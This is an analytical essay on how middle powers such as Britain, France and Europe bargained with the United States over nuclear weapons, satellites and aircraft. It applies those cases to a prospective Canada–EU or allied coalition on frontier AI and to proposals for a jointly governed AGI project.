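| Relation to NATO | Assigned, with an exception for supreme national interests | Outside the integrated command |

### Informed about Cuba

By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Britain had hydrogen bombs and France had atomic ones. Kennedy learned on October 16 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, and he and his advisers spent most of a week deciding on a naval blockade. Macmillan received a message late on October 21 and a full briefing the next day. Kennedy's envoy, Dean Acheson, saw de Gaulle a few hours before Kennedy announced the blockade on television. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult or inform him. Acheson said he had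 come to inform him, and de Gaulle promised his support.

That spring, NATO had adopted guidelines under which the United States would consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time allowed. A blockade was not itself a nuclear attack, but it could have led to one. Kennedy had six days in which to consult the allies, but he kept them out of the decision because he wanted secrecy.

From then on Kennedy did hear Britain's views. Macmillan spoke to him by telephone almost every night, and the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, was a personal friend of his. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that Ormsby-Gore persuaded the president to stop Soviet ships closer to Cuba, so that Moscow had more time to think, though historians dispute whether the navy really moved the interception line. Macmillan offered to disable the 60 American Thor missiles in Britain as part of a settlement. The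 president did not take up the offer, and instead secretly promised to remove similar missiles, called Jupiters, from Turkey, without telling Macmillan, de Gaulle or the Turks.

Ormsby-Gore's role is a good example of what Keohane describes as friends in Washington, and an ambassador from a country without a bomb might have done as much. Countries did not need a bomb to get formal rights to consultation either. American officials preferred loose understandings that preserved their "freedom of action", but they reached them with Britain, Canada and, in the late 1960s, West Germany, according to a National Security Archive collection. West Germany had no nuclear weapons, and Canada held only American warheads.

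Even countries that hosted American weapons could not rely on being consulted. In December 1962, the Americans planned to tell the Turkish and Italian defence ministers that the Jupiter missiles in their countries were obsolete and dangerous, and to propose better arrangements (Bundy (1962), in *Last Conversation with the President before NATO Meeting of December 1962*). Kennedy had already promised to remove the missiles from Turkey.

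### Britain's part in the test ban

Britain has a better claim to have influenced the treaty of August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Its bomb had given it a place in the negotiations since 1958, because it was one of the three countries then testing nuclear weapons. Macmillan wanted a ban more consistently than either superpower. When Kennedy needed Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for American tests in 1962, Macmillan agreed but pressed him to try disarmament talks again before testing.

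Kennedy and Macmillan reaffirmed at Nassau that they wanted a treaty. In March 1963, with the talks stuck, Macmillan wrote to Kennedy urging another effort. They sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a joint proposal in April, and in June he agreed to receive their envoys in Moscow. Kennedy later thanked Macmillan warmly for his persistence. Without the letter, Kennedy might well have waited longer, and both men were out of office by the end of 1963.

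Sceptics point out that Kennedy wanted a ban too, and that the Cuban crisis and a worsening quarrel with China had given Khrushchev his own reasons to agree. In Moscow the American envoy, Averell Harriman, did most of the Western negotiating, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, played a minor part. Macmillan had also hoped to ban underground tests. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept two or three. Macmillan thought the Americans were asking for too many but could not get them to ask for fewer, at least partly because the Senate might then have rejected the treaty. This suggests that Britain had some say in when the talks resumed but very little in what the United States would accept.

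France had no part in the talks, refused to sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. But its refusal attracted attention. Kennedy offered to discuss technical help that would make the French tests unnecessary, and his under secretary of state, George Ball, sent a memorandum that August headed "A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle". De Gaulle wasn't interested. He could stay outside an agreement the Americans cared about, as a coalition with its own frontier model might in a negotiated slowdown, but the treaty took effect without him.

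### Access or autonomy

Britain has had access to American missiles for more than 60 years. The Labour government elected in 1964 kept Polaris, although its manifesto had seemed to promise otherwise, and a later government replaced it with another American missile, Trident. A British prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But Britain has no other long-range missile, so it would gradually lose its nuclear force if the United States refused for long enough to supply or service Trident.

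France gained autonomy, but it paid a great deal more for missiles that were worse for many years. American advice, when it eventually came, saved "time and money", as the French said, but France did not depend on it. When Kissinger held back new help after October 1973, the existing French missiles still worked and French engineers kept working on the next ones.

Neither Britain nor France gained much say in American decisions outside the nuclear partnership. De Gaulle publicly condemned the war in Vietnam, while Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister, refused to send troops but tried to mediate. President Johnson was not noticeably more willing to listen to Britain, which bought American missiles, than to France, which had left NATO's military command. In February 1967 Wilson believed he was close to arranging peace talks through the Soviet premier, who was visiting London. The White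 House then hardened its terms and made Wilson deliver a new letter to the premier.

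## Can a coalition hold together under pressure? European satellites and the Canada–EU alliance

Britain and France dealt with Washington separately, and Kissinger hoped to keep them competing. If they had combined, they might have got better terms, but Washington would have had a reason to offer one of them a deal to break away.

### What it costs to buy one member

Suppose any one of three states can provide a supply worth 30 to the leader. If the three bargain together and split that value evenly with the leader, they get 15, or 5 each. The leader can instead offer one of them 6 to supply it alone. That state gets 1 more than it would under the joint deal, the other two get nothing, and the leader keeps 9 more.

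The leader may not need to pay 6. A state that expects another to sign must choose between the leader's offer and nothing, so it might accept 2. If the leader announces that it will pay only the first state to sign, all three may rush to accept terms that each would have rejected if it had trusted the others.

One remedy is for each member to deposit resources that it loses if it leaves. With a deposit of 4, a state that accepts an offer of 6 keeps only 2, less than the 5 it expects from staying. But the leader would pay a single defector almost 15, because it would lose that much to a united coalition. The deposit must therefore be at least 10, twice each member's expected gain, to make every such offer unattractive. With six members, each expects 2.5, and the deposit would have to be 12.5. Adding members that all supply the same thing therefore makes the coalition easier to break.

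Penalties work the same way in theory. The remaining members could put tariffs on a state that left, for example. But they would have to impose them after the coalition had failed, when tariffs would hurt their own consumers and might recover nothing. A deposit in a common fund is more reliable, which is why Leicht's $500 billion project would require one.

Members can also each contribute something the others cannot replace. If the leader needs a different part from each of three states, a separate deal with one of them gets it nothing. This helps a coalition that is selling to the leader, although each member can then hold out for more than a third of the proceeds. The same arrangement is dangerous for a coalition that is building a rival, because the leader wants that project to fail and only has to win over one member. A rival project is safer if any two of the three states could finish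 it.

### Satellites under an American majority

In August 1964 the United States and other countries, mostly West European, founded Intelsat to run a single worldwide system of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points of support beyond Comsat's share, so the Europeans could block some decisions if they voted together, but they could not pass anything without Comsat.

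France and West Germany belonged to Intelsat, but in June 1967 they agreed to build two satellites of their own, called Symphonie. According to a declassified CIA memorandum, *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to catch up in aerospace, win more of Intelsat's contracts, and have more leverage in talks on space communications. At first they called the satellites experimental, partly to qualify for American technical help, but within months they admitted unofficially that an operational system would follow.

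The partners split the costs equally and insisted on splitting the contracts equally too, so they had to reassign work several times. Choosing a contractor took 16 months. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973.

Symphonie's backers won a concession before they had launched a satellite. Washington had opposed regional satellite systems because they would take traffic from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs while governments could subsidise Symphonie. By December 1970 Intelsat's members had accepted such systems in principle, if they were technically compatible and did not cause "significant economic harm". The CIA attributed this to growing pressure from Symphonie's backers, along with Japan and some other West European countries. Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in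 1973, also capped any member's vote at 40% and phased out Comsat's management. Many members outside Europe wanted those changes too, so Symphonie was only partly responsible for them.

The evidence on contracts is weaker. The non-American share of the work on Intelsat's satellites rose from nothing in the first series to 3% in the second, 6% in the third and at least 28% in the fourth. But Intelsat ordered the fourth series in 1968, and Symphonie's builders did not start on most of its parts until 1970. The Europeans had not yet shown that they could build a communications satellite, so their complaints as Intelsat members may have mattered more than their skill.

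### A launch with conditions

Symphonie was supposed to fly on Europa II, a European rocket whose first stage came from Blue Streak, the missile Britain had cancelled in 1960. Europa II failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and its sponsors soon abandoned it, so France and West Germany had to ask NASA for a launch.

NASA launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, but its contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the American government wanted to keep Europe from building satellites that would compete with American ones. The Europeans had won the right to a regional system inside Intelsat, but that right was of little use while they depended on an American rocket to launch the satellites.

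American officials had been attaching conditions to such launches since 1970, and European ministers responded in July 1973 with a package of projects. West Germany got the lead in Spacelab, a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and France got a new rocket, Ariane. France agreed to pay more than 60% of Ariane's development cost of roughly 2 billion francs and to bear most of the risk of overruns.

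The package gave each of the three governments a reason to stay, because leaving would endanger the project it wanted most. France also paid so much of Ariane's cost that another member's withdrawal would probably not have ended the project. Hubert Curien, who later headed the European Space Agency, said in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* that Symphonie helped lead to the decision to build Ariane. France had wanted its own rocket anyway, so the American conditions may mainly have helped it persuade the others.

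Ariane first flew in December 1979. A French-led company, Arianespace, began selling launches the following year, and in October 1983 an Ariane rocket launched a satellite for Intelsat. According to Arianespace, Ariane rockets had launched 38 Intelsat satellites by 2007, including more than 60% of those then in service.

Ariane gave Europe independence and a good business, but it is harder to find a case where it changed an American decision. NASA lost its say over what European satellites were used for only because Europe no longer needed its permission. In 1984 an American launch company complained that European governments were subsidising Ariane's prices. President Reagan declined to retaliate the following year, after his administration found that American practice was not very different.

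### Galileo and the military signal

Europe had more influence over American plans with Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Civilians around the world already used the Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, but the American military controlled it. The European Commission wanted a civilian alternative and expected it to cost a little over €3 billion to build.

On December 1, 2001, the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object to the frequencies the EU had planned for its encrypted government signal. The United States planned to use the same frequencies for the M-code, a new encrypted signal for its own forces. In a war, it wanted to jam any navigation signal an enemy could use while its forces relied on the M-code, but it could not have jammed the EU's signal without also jamming its own.

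Germany, Britain and the Netherlands already had doubts about the cost, and that month ministers postponed a decision on funding. In January a Commission spokesman described Galileo as almost dead, but in March 2002 the ministers released €450 million for it. American pressure may even have helped the project, because it supported the French argument that Europe should not depend on a system Washington could turn off.

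The United States and Europe signed an agreement on June 26, 2004. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code, the American military signal. It also accepted a design for its open civilian signal that interfered less with the M-code, though European engineers had preferred another. In return, the United States dropped its objections and agreed to use the same basic design for a future GPS civilian signal, so that one receiver could easily use both systems. Each side could now jam the other's signals on a battlefield without losing its own.

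Europe influenced the design of GPS 18 months before it launched even a test satellite, because Washington expected Galileo to be built and to cause problems. As with the independent nuclear forces McNamara disliked, Europe gained concessions by giving up the part that worried the Americans most. It also had its own rocket by then, so Washington could not set launch conditions as it had with Symphonie.

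Galileo did not begin services until December 2016. The private investors who were meant to fund much of it had dropped out by 2007, and European taxpayers paid instead. By 2020 the system had cost roughly three times the original estimate.

### Airbus and the limits on subsidies

Airbus, which Leicht takes as a model, lost a member before it had built anything. Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the first airliner would sell. The British company Hawker Siddeley went on making the wings, with help from a West German loan, so the project kept an essential supplier. Britain rejoined in 1979, when the project looked much more promising.

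American manufacturers complained about the subsidies for years. In July 1992 the two sides agreed to allow the subsidies but limit them. Governments could lend manufacturers up to 33% of the cost of developing a new airliner, to be repaid with interest within 17 years. Indirect help, such as the benefits Boeing got from American military and space research, could not exceed 3% of the industry's turnover. Washington withdrew from the agreement in 2004, after Airbus had overtaken Boeing in deliveries.

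| Project | Governments commit | First use | American or Intelsat response | Years to first use | Years to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symphonie | 1967 | 1974 | Regional systems accepted in principle, 1970 | 7 | 3 |
| Ariane | 1973 | 1979 | Reagan declines to retaliate, 1985 | 6 | 12 |
| Galileo | 2002 | 2016 | Agreement on signals, 2004 | 14 | 2 |
| Airbus | 1969 | 1974 | Agreement on subsidies, 1992 | 5 | 23 |

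### A faster technology and a less patient leader

An AI coalition could not count on this much time. Ariane's engineers knew how much weight they had to lift and into which orbit, and a rocket that could do it was still useful ten years later. Leicht expects a frontier model to stay useful for only about three months. If that pace held, a coalition that took as long as Ariane's did would be 24 models behind by the time it finished its planned model.

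AI can also extend its developer's lead in a way that rockets could not, because AI agents already do much of the work on their successors. A European rocket took some sales from American companies but did little to weaken the United States militarily. If officials in Washington come to believe that a foreign frontier model could do so, they will have a much stronger motive to stop it.

The United States was also fairly tolerant of these projects. It restricted Symphonie but still launched it, and it objected to Galileo but then negotiated. For most of that period it wanted a strong Western Europe as a Cold War ally, which limited how far it would take a quarrel over satellites or aircraft. President Trump, by contrast, has threatened Europe's trade over a much vaguer project.

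### The Canada–EU alliance

Canada and the EU launched their Alliance for the Future at a summit in Montreal on October 30, 2026. Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) describes the alliance's aim as "a common prosperity and economic security space", covering minerals, energy, defence and digital technology. Other like-minded countries may join. According to The Standard, the summit was also due to prepare for Canada to take part in Galileo.

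The most concrete AI measure is Canada's entry into EuroHPC, through which European countries buy supercomputers together. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* lists 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", centres where researchers and companies can train models. Canadians can apply for time on JUPITER, a German machine that ranks fifth in the world, while the best in Canada ranks 95th. They will also be able to use the EU's planned Gigafactories. Canada is building a public AI supercomputer for C$890 million, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, is open to adding it to the network. Canada and the EU also plan to cooperate on cloud services and AI models, and to take the first steps towards a new data cable, since about 80% of Canada's internet traffic now passes through the United States.

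Solomon called this "access to a compute power no one can build alone", although several American companies have built much more alone. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which scientists across Europe share. That is less than 1% of the 3 million in Leicht's plan. Leicht considers pooled computing one of the most obvious things middle powers can do together in the short term. But Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reports that he thinks Canada and Europe still depend on the United States.

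The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed on September 16 that Canada become the EU's first "associate member". That day Trump said this could be a "hostile act". He said it was fine if Europe's intention was good, but he would impose "very heavy tariffs" if it was bad, according to Associated Press' *Trump suggests EU allowing Canada as associate member* (2026). Canada is more exposed to US tariffs than the EU because it sent 71.7% of its goods exports to the United States in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership and wider alliance* (2026). The day after Trump's remarks, Prime Minister Carney told the European Parliament that he was not trying to form "a third bloc" to rival the great powers, as Common Dreams' *After Threatening Canada* reported.

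Germany's resistance was more effective. Diplomats said Berlin led a group of governments that would not endorse associate membership for Canada, a status with no basis in EU law, and that some worried about what other countries might then expect (IBTimes UK's *Canada Loses Shot at Proposed EU 'Associate Member' Status* (2026)). Chancellor Friedrich Merz had proposed associate membership for Ukraine as a step towards full membership, and his officials thought that using the term for Canada, which cannot join, would contradict this. The final statement promised only "an even closer association", which the two sides are to define by their 2027 summit.

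The argument over associate membership continued anyway. On the day of the launch, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) described Canada as becoming the first associate member. Von der Leyen used the term too, and Germany objected again at a meeting of EU ambassadors the following week, according to UA.News' *Berlin again opposes EU associate membership status for Canada*.

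There is little evidence that Trump's threat frightened Germany. A spokesman for Merz welcomed closer ties but questioned the "associate member" label on the day von der Leyen proposed it, apparently before Trump had spoken (Yeni Şafak's *Germany urges rethink of EU 'associate member' label for Canada*). The substance of the alliance survived both the threat and the objection.

This is a mild test, though, because the members have promised each other little. Accounts of the summit mention no pledge to negotiate jointly with American AI developers and no penalty for a member that makes a separate deal. Canada and the EU also still deal with Washington separately, so they are not yet a coalition against the leader in Emerson's sense. American and Canadian trade officials were holding bilateral talks in the days before the summit.

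An adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa made a similar point about bargaining power, saying that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes the adviser as adding, "We don't have the right chips right now," meaning bargaining chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

### Countries with better offers

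Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would join a rival project, partly because the United States could offer them more. He imagines it offering Britain huge investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse.

Britain reportedly asked for such an exemption in June, and South Korea has since announced $950 billion of AI deals with American companies and others. In the earlier calculation, these countries are already receiving offers, while the coalition's share is still hypothetical. Leicht adds that relations with Washington can deteriorate quickly, as Canada's have, and that another cut-off or two might change these countries' minds. Keeping the invitation open may therefore be more useful than it seems, although countries that join late could do little to help a project through its first and most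 vulnerable years.

### Votes inside an American project

Middle powers could also ask for votes in a US-led project. Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Two proposals describe what allies might get in return.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their role in the chip supply chain. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project, or at least require the project's approval for them. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what values it may have and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds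 of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The second condition matters more to the allies. It would require six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The eight allied founders would together own 15% of the project, while later members could buy 23%. The United States could then get the roughly 15 percentage points it needed from later members, even if every other founder objected.

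The list of major decisions also includes deploying a model but not withdrawing one, so in a repeat of June, the United States might be able to cut off its partners with its own 52%. By then the partners would also have given up their fallback, the right to train a comparable model without permission, in exchange for votes that might not protect them from a cutoff.

The proposal does include physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and their leaders would have switches that could disable the data centres. Forethought's author concedes that Washington might not accept the switches, and suggests instead giving each founder the power to destroy only its own chips.

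In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more gradual partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project, increase investment if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. Members would get access to advanced chips, and countries without adequate regulation could not import them. Chip access is a good reason for allies to join, but less of a reason for the United States, which already has the chips.

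### Why Washington might agree

Forethought expects the United States to gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips from the proposal. The allies could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, sell to China or build their own AI. Forethought admits that many of these threats are far outside current politics, but thinks they might not need to be very credible because the United States would be giving up so little. That small concession makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept, but it also means the other countries would gain less from it.

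Allied money is not much of an inducement at present. Belfield expected training runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, but the richest companies have kept paying for them. Five of those companies will probably spend $700 billion or more this year, and even $50 billion from the allies would add only about 7% to that. Allied money would be a stronger inducement if investors lost confidence, or if the US government took over frontier development and had to pay for it.

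Washington had a better reason to share control of Intelsat. An international telephone call needed equipment in both countries, and in most countries a state telephone monopoly owned that equipment. The Americans could launch satellites alone but could not run a profitable service without partners. An American AI company, by contrast, can use its best model at home without anyone's cooperation. It needs foreign customers for revenue and foreign suppliers for new chips, but neither dependence gives allies the control over daily operations that the telephone monopolies had.

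The author thinks Washington would concede more if it expected AI to improve itself extremely fast, because it would then take its allies' more extreme threats seriously. But Washington might also decide that sharing control of such a system was too dangerous, or that it would soon need no help. The author thinks American leaders will more likely see AI as important in the way electricity or the internet was. The allies would then have to argue mostly from cost and supply.

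Intelsat's history might make an American negotiator cautious. The United States started with 61% of the votes but was capped at 40% nine years later, after its partners demanded better terms for a permanent agreement. Forethought's treaty would also be provisional, with permanent terms due within five years of the project's success or by 2045. The allies could hope for a similar improvement only if the United States still needed them when they renegotiated.
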